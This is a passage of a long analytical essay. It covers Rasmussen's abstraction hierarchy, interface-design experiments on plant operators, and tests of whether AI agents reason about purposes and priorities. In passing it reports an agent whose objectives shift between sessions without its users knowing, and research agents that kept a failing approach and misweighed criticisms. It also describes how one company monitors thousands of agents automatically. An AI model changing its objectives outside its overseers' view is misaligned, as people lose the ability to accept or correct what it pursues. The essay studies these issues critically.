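If people are to keep the upper levels while machines take the lower ones, they must be able to reason well about balances and purposes without seeing the equipment. Psychologists have studied reasoning about balances and purposes since at least the 1940s, and their evidence mostly suggests that people can do it. There is hardly any evidence on whether they can do it without seeing the equipment, because people in the main experiments received both functional information and the state of the components.

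### What people say while they solve a problem

Verbal protocols are transcripts of people talking aloud while they work. Vicente and Rasmussen trace the studies that bear on the abstraction hierarchy back to the psychologist Otto Selz, and then to Karl Duncker, who recorded people solving practical problems. In Duncker's best-known problem, a doctor has to destroy a stomach tumour with rays, but rays strong enough to do so would also destroy the healthy tissue they pass through.

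People typically began with a general aim, such as keeping the rays away from healthy tissue. They next looked for a way to achieve it, such as using a free path to the stomach, and only then for a specific path, such as the gullet. Another aim, weakening the rays on their way through the body, led to the idea of crossing several weak beams at the tumour. Each step was a means of achieving the one before it, just as each level down in Rasmussen's hierarchy is a means of achieving the level above.

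Nearly all the studies mentioned earlier, including the psychologist Adriaan de Groot's work on chess masters and Risø's on electronic troubleshooters, found the same order. Vicente (2001), in *Cognitive engineering research at Risø from 1962–1979*, points out that the professionals in Risø's field studies did representative tasks in representative settings, so their reasoning was not a response to an artificial puzzle.

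In the troubleshooting study, which Rasmussen and a colleague reported in 1974, the technicians relied on long runs of quick checks, each of which showed only whether a reading was good or bad. They spent little effort working out how the particular instrument functioned. A technician can therefore move from the whole device to a small part, in the order the hierarchy predicts, without understanding much about the functions in between.

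A protocol can show that a person can describe a system in functional terms, and when he does so, but it is a poor record of what he does from practice, because people can't report steps they don't consciously take. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed experts about more than a hundred difficult decisions in firefighting, military operations and engineering design. They found that even in non-routine events, which would be expected to call for analysis, the experts often recognized a familiar kind of situation and acted on the first plausible plan. In another study that Vicente and Rasmussen cite, Alex Kirlik trained people on a complex supervisory task and then explained their performance with a model that relied almost entirely on perception and action. Experts may seldom need to reason at the upper levels, even if they can.

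The order of the remarks also has more than one possible explanation. A television technician usually starts with a customer's complaint that there is no picture, which describes function, so he would have to begin there however he organized his knowledge. Starting high in the hierarchy does not by itself make a person good at the task. De Groot's weaker chess players reasoned in much the same way as his masters, who differed mainly in how quickly they saw what mattered on the board.

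Some of these doubts shrink if the researcher also watches what people do. Umbers (1976) used both observation and the engineers' own reports in a field study of engineers who ran a gas grid. But everyone in such a study has the equipment available as well as its purpose, so the study can't show how they would manage with less.

### Seeing a relation and working it out

Reasoning with abstract quantities can also produce large errors. The psychologist Egon Brunswik gave people two versions of a size-judgement task, one done by eye and the other by arithmetic. More people got the exact answer by arithmetic, but the standard deviation of their answers was over ten times as large, because a slip in a calculation can produce an answer far from the truth. Judgements by eye were rarely exact but nearly always close. Kenneth Hammond and colleagues later found the same kind of extreme error when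 expert highway engineers made judgements analytically.

Vicente and Rasmussen conclude that an operator who has to subtract one meter reading from another to check a mass balance may make a wild error during an emergency. If the display draws the inflow, outflow and change in volume so that an imbalance is visible, the operator can see the problem without calculating. They don't claim that perception is always better than calculation, and they add that people can rely on it only where they have enough experience to know what to look for.

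How a display shows a relation also matters. One team of psychologists found that a diagram didn't help people with Duncker's tumour problem. Another team then drew a diagram that made the problem's critical features easy to see, and it did help. A display can therefore contain functional information but fail to convey it, so a null result with any single display is hard to interpret.

### Adding the middle levels to a simulated plant

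The best-known experiments used DURESS, a computer simulation of a small heating plant. It resembles the heated tank described earlier, but has two reservoirs, each with its own target temperature and demand for water, and two streams of feedwater that can supply either reservoir. Vicente and Rasmussen argue in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II* that operators of such plants need a special display because they can't see the properties relevant to their goals, such as a tank's energy balance, with the unaided eye.

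Vicente's first experiment compared two displays of this plant. The "physical" display showed the settings of the components and the variables the operator was supposed to keep on target. The "physical and functional" display added higher-order variables, such as flows and stores of mass and energy. The participants were either novices or experts in the theory behind such plants.

Participants watched the plant for only 25 to 30 seconds in each trial. The plant worked normally in some trials and had a single fault in others. In the rest, the readings changed at random and broke the laws of physics. After each trial, participants tried to recall the final value of every variable and diagnose the plant's condition. They had one session to get used to each display, with no training in diagnosis and no feedback, and they didn't know which faults would appear or how often. These conditions made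 the faults unfamiliar, so nobody could succeed by remembering a pattern.

People diagnosed the plant better with the physical and functional display, but mainly the experts benefited. Those who remembered the functional variables accurately also tended to diagnose accurately, while memory for the physical variables had no significant relation to diagnosis. Memory was worse on the random trials, even though the display looked the same. The functional display therefore probably helped because its variables were related in a way the experts understood, not merely because it was a more memorable picture.

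Vicente and Rasmussen report the direction of these results but not their size, and present them as preliminary support. The functional display also contained more information in total, so some of the improvement might have come from having more readings of any kind.

The physical display already included the plant's goals, so it gave people information from both the top and the bottom of the hierarchy. The extra variables added information from the middle, showing which flow of water or heat connects a valve setting to a temperature. The experiment therefore supports showing people the balances and processes that link equipment to purpose. It doesn't support the idea that knowing the purpose is enough, because both groups knew it.

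The finding also applies less widely because it was experts who benefited. A mass balance on a screen is useful to someone who knows what it means when the balance does not close. A supervisor appointed for his judgement about priorities, with no training in the physics, would be more like Vicente's novices.

### Six months with the same plant

Because watching a plant for half a minute is very different from running one, Christoffersen, Hunter and Vicente had people control DURESS II, an interactive version of the simulation, over six months. *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* describes their comparison of a display based on ecological interface design principles with a more conventional one in the style of a piping and instrumentation diagram. Participants started the plant up, adjusted it, shut it down and dealt with routine and non-routine faults. At the end,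 each participant switched to the other display.

On normal trials, the two groups eventually took about the same time on average, although people with the conventional display still had occasional trials that took much longer than usual. When faults occurred, people with the ecological display on average detected them sooner, diagnosed them more accurately and compensated for them faster.

Only six people took part, three with each display, and they differed greatly from one another. With groups this small, one person can account for most of the difference between them. If two people diagnose 50 per cent of faults correctly and a third diagnoses 95 per cent, their group averages 65 per cent, even though its typical member may be no better than people in the other group. The long period of practice makes the study valuable, but six people are too few to estimate reliably how large the effect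 would be among operators in general.

In a later analysis (1998) of the same participants, Christoffersen and colleagues examined what the participants had learned about the plant. The ecological display could lead to well-organized functional knowledge and good performance, but only in people who thought about its feedback. Someone who used it superficially could end up with shallow knowledge and poor performance. A person can watch a balance for months as he would watch a warning light, without using it to reason about the plant. In Rasmussen's terms, he would be using the display's symbols as signs.

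Janzen and Vicente (1998) asked more directly which levels people use. They divided the display of a simulated heating plant into windows, each showing one of four levels, so that participants had to choose which level to look at. Participants ran the plant for about an hour each weekday for about a month. Those who looked more often at the functional levels controlled the plant more accurately in normal conditions and diagnosed faults more accurately. Those who used functional information efficiently also compensated for faults faster.

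This fits the claim that functional information helps, but the participants chose their own windows. Those who already understood the plant may have chosen the functional windows because they knew how to use them. If so, making weaker operators look at those windows would help them little. The successful participants also did not stay at the upper levels. They still had to set the valves and heaters, and the window for those was always available.

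### Faults with a procedure and faults without one

Risø had tried functional displays well before DURESS. Goodstein (1985), in *Computer Aided Operation of Complex Systems*, reports experiments in Denmark and Norway with a small-scale simulation of a plant like a pressurised water reactor. Participants had to identify the state of the plant, and the displays showed flows and stores of mass and energy, which operators did not normally see in control rooms of the time. With suitable training and practice, the participants learned to search for this information and use it.

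This modest result shows that people can learn to use functional displays, but not that they control a reactor better with them. Goodstein also warns against comparing the simulator with the full-scale ones used for training. According to the report, automation may weaken operators' feel for the plant, but in 1985 poor processing and display of information often handicapped them more.

Burns, Lau and colleagues (2008) ran a much more realistic test. Licensed operators worked in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces the whole plant, using traditional displays, "advanced" displays designed around users' needs, or ecological displays. Only some scenarios had a procedure to follow. The researchers measured situation awareness, meaning how well the operators knew what was happening in the plant and what was likely to happen next.

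On two separate measures, operators had better awareness with the ecological displays in scenarios without a procedure, mainly while they were still detecting the problem. In the other conditions the displays brought no such improvement, and operators using them sometimes did worse on individual measures. Burns and colleagues concluded that the method needed further development, especially to work with procedures.

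This pattern is close to what we would expect from Vicente and Rasmussen's three classes of event. An operator with a good procedure may even find a picture of the energy balance distracting. But the experiment measured awareness, and an operator may understand a disturbance well and still choose a poor response. The advantage was also mainly in detection, the part of the job that a computer checking balances might most easily take over.

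The results extend beyond thermal-hydraulic plants. Duez and Vicente (2005), in *Ecological interface design and computer network management*, tested the method on a computer network, whose structure keeps changing as people add and remove devices. Participants with the functional display detected faults faster overall. When faults were frequent, they also found more of them and diagnosed them more accurately. Network faults don't violate the conservation of mass, so the benefit does not seem to depend on having a physical law to check against.

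*Ecological Interface Design for Fault Diagnosis of Automated Advice in ATC* summarizes an air traffic control experiment that Borst, Bijsterbosch, van Paassen and Mulder published in 2017. Controllers monitored a system that detected conflicts between aircraft and recommended resolutions, and they intervened when the advice looked wrong. Explicit links between means and ends also led them to take control from the automation, whether or not it was at fault.

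Whether this does harm depends on how good the controller's own solutions are. Suppose the system gives 100 recommendations, of which 5 are wrong, and a controller overrides 20, including all 5. He has caught every error but also rejected 15 sound recommendations. That does no harm if his own solutions are just as safe, but if he is slower or less accurate than the system, the 15 unnecessary interventions could do more harm than the 5 errors would have. A display that shows a supervisor several good ways to reach a goal gives him more reason to prefer his own.

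Supervisors can also make the opposite mistake. In the studies by Morey and colleagues mentioned earlier, nurses and nursing students judged how urgently hospital patients needed attention, with and without predictions from an AI system. Accurate predictions helped them, but strongly misleading ones made their judgements much worse, even though the patients' data were on the screen and contradicted the predictions. A supervisor who has the lower-level information therefore won't necessarily use it to check a machine's conclusion.

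### Roles and levels in two energy companies

All these experiments presented the levels to individuals or control room crews. In a company, different people may work at different levels, and their employer may have arranged it that way. Stanton, Salmon and colleagues interviewed staff at an energy distribution company for *The role of the abstraction hierarchy in team performance* (2004) and found that team members worked mainly at different levels, depending on their role.

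The 2006 study *Levels of abstraction in human supervisory control teams* extended this to teams in two companies and was more specific. Managers worked at the levels of functional purpose and abstract function, while operational staff worked at physical function and physical form. The roles in these teams divided the levels roughly as the common belief divides them between people and machines.

In that summary of the findings, neither group works mainly at the level of generalized function, which connects the balances to the equipment. Somebody has to make that connection whenever a manager's decision depends on what the network can do. For example, a manager who wants to reduce the load on an overheated cable without cutting off a hospital's power needs to know which substations can supply the hospital by another route. A technician working alone would answer that by mentally moving down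 two levels, but in a team one person has to ask another, and each has to understand enough of the other's level to frame the question and judge the reply.

The researchers treat both groups as parts of a wider problem-solving system that includes people and technology. The managers had colleagues working at the bottom of the hierarchy, so the finding is a poor precedent for a supervisor who works only at the top. It also describes how two companies divided the work, and doesn't show that this division was better than another. The interviews have the same weakness as verbal protocols. A manager asked about his job will probably talk about targets and budgets, and an engineer about switches and cables, even if each spends part of the day on the other's concerns.

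### Purposes without equipment

In Vicente's first experiment, the people who did worse could see both the goals of the plant and the component settings. A supervisor who could see only the goals would have less information than they did. Adding the balances would help him notice that something was wrong, but he would often still not know what to do.

In the heated tank, a crack in the outlet pipe let half a kilogram of water escape each second. A crack in the floor of the tank that leaked at the same rate would be identical at the top two levels of the hierarchy. In both cases, the tank receives 5 kilograms of water a second, the customer gets 5, the stored water falls by 0.5 kilograms a second, and the heater draws 418 kilowatts.

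| | Crack in the outlet pipe | Crack in the tank floor |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery to the customer | 5 kg/s at 40 °C | 5 kg/s at 40 °C |
| Change in stored water | −0.5 kg/s | −0.5 kg/s |
| Power drawn by the heater | 418 kW | 418 kW |
| Flow through the outlet pump | 5.5 kg/s | 5 kg/s |
| Effect of closing the valve between tank and pump | Stops the leak | Leaves the leak running |

A supervisor who has to choose between keeping the customer supplied and protecting the heater needs the last two rows. If a pipe is cracked, he can save the water in the tank by cutting off the customer, but if the floor is cracked, the tank will keep losing water even after he does so. His priorities may be sound, but he can't apply them without knowing which ones the equipment can still meet.

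He also has no way to check the balances, which a computer calculates from sensors on the equipment. Vicente and Rasmussen list this among the limits of their method. Sensors are noisy, and the designer's model of the plant is never exact. Using a simulated pasteurisation plant, Reising and Sanderson (2004) found that an ecological display may lead to poor diagnosis if the plant has only the minimum of instruments. An operator who receives only the calculated balance must trust it or ask about it, whereas access to the individual readings would give him some chance of noticing a false one.

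It may be enough for a supervisor to ask a machine about the pumps, valves and pipes, much as the managers in the energy companies could rely on their engineers. None of these experiments tested that arrangement. A direct test would give one group the whole hierarchy and another only the purposes and balances, along with a machine that answers questions about the equipment and is sometimes wrong. The important measure would be how often the second group acted on a false answer, because on the present evidence a supervisor who sees only the upper levels has little means of detecting one.

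## How far AI systems reason about purposes and priorities

The argument for leaving the upper levels to people relies on the premise that machines cannot do knowledge-based reasoning in unfamiliar situations. When Rasmussen set out his framework, a plant's automatic controller could hold a target value but had no representation of the reason for it. A language model can explain the reason, but its explanation is weak evidence of reasoning, because the model has learned from a great deal of text about goals and can produce more of it whether or not the goals affect its next decision. A better test is to change the purpose or the circumstances and see whether the decision changes in the right way.

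### Four tests

The first test is whether a system can *derive target states from a stated purpose*. In the heated tank, the customer needs 5 kilograms of water a second at 40 °C, and the heater supplies 418 kilowatts. Suppose the owner tells an AI system only that the customer now needs the water at 45 °C. The system should work out that the heater must supply 5 × 4.18 × 25 = 522.5 kilowatts, and check that the heater can do so. A system that replies only that it will "adjust the heating to meet the customer's needs" has not derived a target state.

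A system may also *notice that a target no longer serves its purpose*. Suppose the customer uses the water to rinse a product, then switches to a product that water at 40 °C spoils. The plant still meets its target, so no alarm sounds. The system passes if it sees the new product in the order records and raises the problem without being asked. It should also stay quiet when the customer changes something irrelevant, such as the packaging. Otherwise, a system that questioned every target would pass.

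Another test is whether the system can *trade one priority against another*. Suppose the outlet pipe cracks, the reserve will last 30 minutes, and this time nobody can raise the inflow. If the repair crew is due in 10 minutes, the system has good reason to keep supplying the customer. If the crew is due in an hour, it should cut off the supply to protect the heater. Its choice should change with the crew's arrival time but stay the same when somebody rewords the question. An essay by the system on why supply and safety both matter doesn't show that its choices would meet either condition.

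The ability to *propose a change of purpose* is the hardest to mark because there is no answer key, so somebody who knows the plant has to judge each proposal. For example, the system might find that the customer wastes a third of the heat and that a school next door could use it. The system passes if it suggests heating the school too, explains what the customer would lose, and leaves the decision to the plant's owner.

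A system's objectives can also change without a proposal. *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* (Lou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may behave differently from one session to the next because its developer has updated the model, somebody has edited its instructions, or its stored memory brings up different information. Users may not know about the change. An agent that changes in this way hasn't passed the fourth test, because nobody had the chance to accept or reject the new objective.

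A model's text can look convincing without passing any of these tests. In *TEAM-SimHRA*, Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) had language models play the crews at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. A prompt set each agent's expertise, duties, rank and behaviour under stress, and the software fed in plant events from the historical record. The simulated Three Mile Island crew had a decision delay of 134.8 minutes, compared with 138 minutes in the real accident.

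The simulation gives no evidence about whether a language model would have saved the reactor, even though the models seemed to struggle with the same problem as the operators. After each round, a moderator agent checked the conversation for behaviour such as a historically implausible recovery, and added hidden guidance to the prompt of any agent that strayed. If an agent had worked out early that the relief valve was stuck, the moderator might have steered it back towards the mistake. The simulation is meant for studying how rank and silence affect a team, and even as a historical imitation it passed only 43.5 per cent of its face-validity checks for Three Mile Island.

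None of the studies below set out to run the four tests, so their results match them only roughly.

### Finding faults in industrial plants

Most research on language models in plants is about equipment. *Constructing Dynamic Master Logic Models as Knowledge Graphs for Complex System Diagnostics* (2026) reviews this work and finds that most studies concern identifying or classifying faults, predicting failures, or supporting decisions with sensor and maintenance data.

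*When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) uses the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant on which researchers compare diagnostic methods. The language model receives evidence about one run of the plant and a fixed reference sheet. The sheet groups 41 measurements and 11 controllable variables into subsystems. It also lists six candidates, described as the complete set: normal operation and five disturbances, such as the loss of one feed or a sticking valve in the condenser's cooling water. The model must answer with one candidate and nothing else.

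Even a perfect score on this task would be little evidence that the model can handle unfamiliar situations, because someone has already listed the faults. If the plant developed a sixth disturbance, the model would have no way to report it. It also couldn't indicate that a disturbance was too small to affect production, or that the operators should give up some production to protect the reactor. The experiment tests diagnosis, so it is reasonable for it to leave out purposes, but its results can't support a claim about them.

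*S2S-FDD* (2026) gives the language model more to decide. The data come from a facility at Cranfield University that sends measured flows of water, oil and air into a pressurised system. On each turn, the model either calls an analysis tool or names a fault, up to a fixed number of retries. It works "zero-shot", without solved examples to copy, which is closer to diagnosing an unfamiliar event than choosing from a list would be. The model chooses what to examine next, much as Rasmussen's technicians did, but the goal of finding the fault stays fixed.

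Engineers are more cautious about letting a language model control a plant. According to *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (2026), language models currently work best in control rooms as backup assistants. The paper reviews a voice and image assistant for assembly line operators and a program that turns control-loop readings into pictures so that a vision model can spot a sticking valve. It also mentions tests of AI agents in advanced plant control. Because engineers keep the models in a backup role, where the operator makes the choices between supply and safety and the assistant rarely has to, the third test remains untried. Their caution may be due as much to the harm a mistake could do as to any known weakness in the models' reasoning.

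### Machine-made descriptions of purpose

Language models may also help write the descriptions that supervisors use. *Complex System Diagnostics Using a Knowledge Graph-Informed and Large Language Model-Enhanced Framework* (2025) combines a language model with a dynamic master logic model, a hierarchy that links a system's functional objectives to the structures that achieve them. These links resemble Rasmussen's means-ends relations. The framework covers both building and using the hierarchy. *Constructing Dynamic Master Logic Models as Knowledge Graphs for Complex System Diagnostics* also uses language models to build such hierarchies from engineering documents. The software retrieves relevant passages, and the language model turns them into a network of items and labelled links, such as "pump A supports cooling".

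Using a language model to extract functions from technical documents could save analysts a great deal of work, but the result depends on what the documents contain. Manuals often leave out the designer's reasons, as Rasmussen and Goodstein found. A model can extract the stated function of a pump, but if nobody wrote down why the designer chose two small pumps instead of one large one, the model has to leave a gap or guess. A gap would at least prompt an operator to ask, whereas a plausible guess would look just like the designer's own reason.

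*Using Large Language Models for Abstraction of Planning Domains* (2025) compares machine-made and expert-made abstractions in automated planning. A planning domain is a formal list of the actions available to a machine, with the conditions and effects of each. The language model receives a detailed domain and writes a more abstract one. For example, a delivery robot's actions of opening the gripper, lowering the arm and lifting a box might become the single action "pick up the box".

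One program checks the syntax of the new version, and another tries to find a plan with it. Human experts then compare it with an abstraction that a knowledge engineer made earlier. They check that the model has kept the important details and removed those that don't matter for the abstraction's purpose. This human check is necessary because a planner can find a plan even when something important is missing. If the abstract domain omits the robot's battery, the planner may choose a route that the robot can't finish.

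The experts can't just count differences from the sample, because there may be more than one correct abstraction and the language model often uses different names. Analysts who build Rasmussen's hierarchies have the same difficulty, as Naikar and colleagues' procedure showed. A planning domain also lists actions, while the abstraction hierarchy describes a plant independently of any task. The comparison therefore provides a good way to test machine-made abstraction hierarchies, but no evidence of how good they would be.

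In engineering design, the purpose usually comes from the engineer. Marini and Krus (2026), in *Context Operations to Architecture Modelling Output from Large Language Models*, describe how to assemble the instructions and reference material for a language model that drafts a system's architecture, and then score the draft on how well it complies with the engineer's intent. They report that standard chat tools give incomplete, only partly compliant results and that purpose-built applications do better. They also want engineers to review the output carefully.

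Marini and Krus discuss a weakness that bears on the first two tests. Language models tend to use material at the beginning and end of a long input better than material in the middle. If the purpose of a cooling system appears only on page 40 of an 80-page specification, a language model might draft a component that fits the neighbouring paragraphs but defeats that purpose. Marini and Krus know of no work showing how much this matters in systems design.

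### Running a business

When an AI system runs a shop in a trial, the designers have fixed its purpose in advance, although the trial can look like a test of purpose. Suppose the score is the money in the account at the end of the year. The shop sells 100 sandwiches a day at a profit of $1 each. After a price cut, it sells 150 at a profit of 50 cents each, so the daily profit falls from $100 to $75. A system that keeps the lower price because its sales target is 150 has failed the second test, and its score will be lower as a result.

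The accounts won't show how the system weighs profit against anything else. A shopkeeper might accept a smaller profit to avoid cutting an employee's hours, or suggest that the owner close the shop on Sundays. If the trial counts only money, a system that did either would get a lower score. To use the third and fourth tests, the trial would need several purposes and a judge who understood the owner's priorities.

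Such a judge has a difficult job. Lou and colleagues observe that people often assess an AI agent's work by its usefulness, its fit with the situation and whether those affected find it acceptable, so there may be no single correct answer. Coherent writing can also hide weak evidence. They warn that repeated exchanges between a person and an agent may amplify a misunderstanding they were expected to correct. Their commentary is theoretical and has no trial data, so it helps show what a business trial should measure but doesn't settle whether the premise holds in business.

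### What AI companies report about their own research

AI companies use their own models in their research and have published figures on this use. Epoch AI, a research institute, divides the research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Deciding what to work on is closest to purposes and priorities, while building and running mostly concern means.

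OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) is self-reported. The company says it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of the text the agents produced. OpenAI also says that "people still set our research priorities", and that people choose which findings to follow up and when to expand, halt or release a system.

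The small share for planning is hard to interpret. A decision to drop a project may take one sentence, while the code for the project takes thousands of lines, so planning would make up little of the text even if agents did all of it. The share also depends on what researchers ask agents to do. The statement about priorities describes who sets them, and it would still be true if agents were better at setting them but had never been allowed to try.

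OpenAI also reports that, over six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An automated classifier judged which tasks succeeded. OpenAI takes this as a sign that agents still need "significant human steering". But the published share doesn't separate interventions that concern the purpose, such as a researcher telling the agent that it is solving the wrong problem, from those that don't, such as a researcher supplying a missing password.

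OpenAI's account also describes a choice between priorities that the company made itself. In August, it tightened the security rules for its Astra model, and in the following week the computing power that went to Astra-class models in the analysed training work fell by 59.2 per cent. The share for other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which offset about 85 per cent of the drop, so the company changed which work went ahead more than how much work it did.

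Anthropic published a different measure, also self-reported, on 17 September. It says its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February, on Epoch AI's scale of automation. The definitions below follow Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* and *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) from the Chinese news site IT之家.

| Level | What the AI does |
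|---|---|
| AL0 | Nothing; people do all the work |
| AL1 and AL2 | Assists (the press accounts do not define the two levels separately) |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Does large parts of a task under close human direction |
| AL4, "leads" | Completes most of a task from a high-level prompt, while a human supervises |
| AL5 | Identifies a problem, determines the work needed, develops and tests a solution and deploys it, with no human involved |

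More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above in August, and none was at AL5. Only AL5 requires the AI to identify the problem. At AL4, a person still writes the prompt that starts the task, so Claude could be rated as leading all of Anthropic's research without ever having chosen what to investigate.

When a company runs tens of thousands of agents, human supervision can't mean that somebody watches each one. According to Mint, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of these transcripts reach a person each week.

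According to IT之家, Anthropic calculated the index by collecting about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorting them into categories, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Because Anthropic develops Claude, generous ratings would raise the company's own score. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges this risk and the lack of a standard method. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that the company also plans to bring in outside evaluators.

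METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, examined an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February 2026 risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. The new index relies on work records, so not all of these objections apply to it. But in January 2026 *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warned that public evidence on the automation of AI research depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies, and both sets of September figures fit that description.

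### Choosing the next step

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that "large performance gaps persist" when it has to choose goals.

The contrast is clearest in a project on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score ranged from the weak supervisor's performance alone to the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of this gap in roughly a week. Claude-based agents closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of about $18,000.

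The agents did well on the first test because they designed every experiment themselves, although people had chosen the problem and the scoring. The method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models. A high score was useful only as a sign that the method would work on such models, so the target had begun to diverge from the purpose. The second test checks for this kind of gap, which a system that sees only its score has no reason to look for.

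Anthropic also compared Claude's choices with those of its researchers at 129 moments in real working sessions when a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. It showed various Claude models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64 per cent.

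Anthropic acknowledges the bias in this comparison. If a researcher gets 90 of 100 such decisions right, an experiment that uses only the other 10 could find the machine ahead even if it would have done worse on the 90. The improvement between models is more informative than the win rate because every model faced the same decisions, although a Claude model did the judging. The decisions were also about how to pursue an investigation that a researcher had already chosen. They come between the first and second tests, and none involved asking whether the investigation was worth doing.

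### Research questions without a score

Company figures tend to cover tasks with checkable outcomes. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied how agents do without a fixed score to improve. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One question was how the personas of language models are structured and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect new data that don't fit a certain kind of model.

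For each question, an agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments, and full web access. Its purpose was to write a paper worthy of a top conference. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers from 1 to 6, as they would for a conference. They gave one a 2 and the other a 1, and rejected both.

The agents did best on the first test. They worked out reasonable hypotheses from the question, and both reviewers noticed that these resembled their own early ideas. Their experiments were much worse. The agents dismissed promising hypotheses after trying them on small data sets that were hand-picked or synthetic. In the persona project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other agent tried a few signals from inside a model without success and concluded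 that no such signal could work, which the reviewer Viet Nguyen called "a huge leap".

The results on the second test are odder. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers, including a subagent that saw only the finished paper and a conference review form. In about fifteen rounds of revision, this subagent never recommended acceptance. Each agent knew that its paper was below the standard, and one said so in its completion report. But they never went back to choose a different approach. They narrowed their claims and added caveats, now aiming for a paper that nobody could call dishonest instead of one worth publishing.

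The agents also weighed priorities badly. The AI reviews contained many of the criticisms that the human experts considered most damning, such as the use of hand-picked examples, but listed them beside numerous minor points, and the agents treated them all as about equally important. Both agents also left more than half of their model budget unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it and the papers were failing. Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, so the conference would have rejected them unread.

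Kirgis and colleagues had fixed the research questions, so their experiment couldn't test whether an agent would propose a better one.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred the methods they had used themselves. Conference reviewing is unreliable even without these problems. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. But both reviewers of the AI-written papers were confident, and the scores were far from the borderline. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same failures appeared. They plan further runs with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, and the results could differ.

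### How much of the premise survives

A few clear cases are enough to refute a premise about what machines cannot do. Anthropic describes one in which a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little explanation. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours instead of the normal two to three days.

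This story doesn't show how often Claude succeeds, because companies pick their best stories. Kirgis and colleagues' experiment provides independent support. When four rented machines kept restarting, an agent found that a system directory was missing and repaired the fault. Across the two projects, the agents overcame every such obstacle except one bug in the software that ran them. Nine of the eleven collaborators who had made a prediction about this expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. Finding an unlisted fault by testing possible causes is knowledge-based reasoning by Rasmussen's definition, so the premise is false for software.

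It may still hold for some physical plants. An agent repairing software can rerun a failed job dozens of times with little consequence, but nobody can let it try valve settings on a working reactor. The plant studies above don't settle the question, because they limit the task to diagnosis, and one also supplies the complete list of faults.

The results by test are as follows, for the studies described here.

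| Test | Industrial plants | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Deriving target states from a purpose | Barely tested, since the studies supply the goal | Strong when people provide a score; without one, good hypotheses and poor experiments |
| Noticing that a target no longer serves its purpose | Not tested | Poor; agents knew their papers were failing and kept to the same approach |
| Trading one priority against another | Not tested | Poor; agents gave serious and minor criticisms similar weight and left money unspent |
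| Proposing a change of purpose | Not tested | Not tested |

For business, all four entries would have to remain open on Lou and colleagues' theoretical account.

Results from AI research don't fit the argument that people should handle the unfamiliar cases at every level of the hierarchy, including jammed valves and broken computers. AI agents now deal with many unfamiliar equipment faults, but they do worse at judging whether a line of work still serves its purpose. This is closer to the common belief that people should keep the upper levels, but the support for that belief now comes from a direct comparison between people and machines rather than from a general limit on what machines can do.

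This comparison supports only the claim that people reason about purposes and priorities better than AI systems do. It relies on two rejected papers and on what two companies say about themselves, and a newer model could reverse the result. It also leaves out the fourth test, where people may hold their position more because nobody has asked a machine to propose a purpose than because their judgement is better.

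## Whether a person can hold the purpose while AI chooses the means

If people still judge purposes better than AI systems do, and AI agents can repair faults that nobody listed, a person could state what Rasmussen calls the functional purpose and let the AI choose all the processes and equipment that serve it. The work that Anthropic describes Claude as "leading" already comes close to this arrangement.

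### Why the proposal is attractive

Purposes are few and usually change slowly. The owner of the heated tank wants it to supply 5 kilograms of water a second at 40 °C. Over 20 years he might replace the pump three times and the heater twice without changing that purpose, because different equipment can serve it. A person could keep track of one purpose even if they could never follow the thousands of decisions a machine makes each day.

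People have also long directed experts whose work they could not do. A shipowner tells a captain which port to sail for, and a patient agrees to an operation that only the surgeon can perform. We don't usually conclude that the captain has taken over the owner's purposes. Similarly, the owners of a power station can set its purpose without knowing how to run it.

An expert has more to go on than a statement of purpose. Rasmussen and Goodstein write that cooperation between people depends partly on a shared background that makes each side's goals and values predictable, mutual obligations, and continual learning about each other. A captain with orders to reach Rotterdam by Friday knows without asking that he should still stop for a drowning sailor. Still, owners and experts often misunderstand each other or want different things. Economists call this the principal–agent problem, and CSET compares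 it to the difficulty of specifying goals for machine learning systems. A language model has learned a great deal from text about what people normally want, so it may fill many of the same gaps in its instructions as the captain does. How many it fills, and how well, has to be tested and can't be inferred from the long history of hiring experts.

### Specification and control

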